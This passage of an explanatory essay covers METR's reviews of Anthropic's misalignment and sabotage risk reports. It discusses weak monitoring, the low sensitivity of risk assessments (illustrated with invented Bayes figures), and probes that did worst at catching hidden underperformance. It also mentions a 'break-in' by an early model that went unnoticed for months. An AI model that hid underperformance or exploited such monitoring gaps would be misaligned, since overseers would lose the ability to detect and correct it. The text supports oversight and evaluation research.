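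Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

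In terms of Bayes' rule, METR doubted the sensitivity of the whole assessment. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company's methods would give a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. That verdict would favour low risk by a factor of only about 1.6, reducing a 10% prior probability of high risk to 6.6%. Nobody has measured how often such an assessment would miss a dangerous model. The experience with adversarial training could help to measure this if the training produced misaligned models and the assessors tried to identify them without being told which they were.

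METR thinks the risk is low because it judges that models lack the ability to cause a catastrophe. That argument doesn't depend on reading a model's aims from its activations, but tests of ability can miss things too. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and the probes did worst at detecting hidden underperformance. The argument from limited ability also weakens as models become more capable, so later reports will have to rely more on detection.

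Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitors. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already pointed out that a model's reasoning could be misaligned without the evaluations making this obvious. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. The fourth break-in, which Anthropic found in August, had involved an early version of that model in January. It happened during a test, not in public use, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote. But a serious incident had gone undiscovered for about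 seven months, so a few weeks without a known incident are weaker evidence than they seemed.

Outside evaluators could test a developer's monitors directly if they had enough access. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that evaluators work inside the company to check its safety claims. Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation behind the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. METR expects different terms for its future work with Anthropic, which has since published a plan to give independent evaluators more access.
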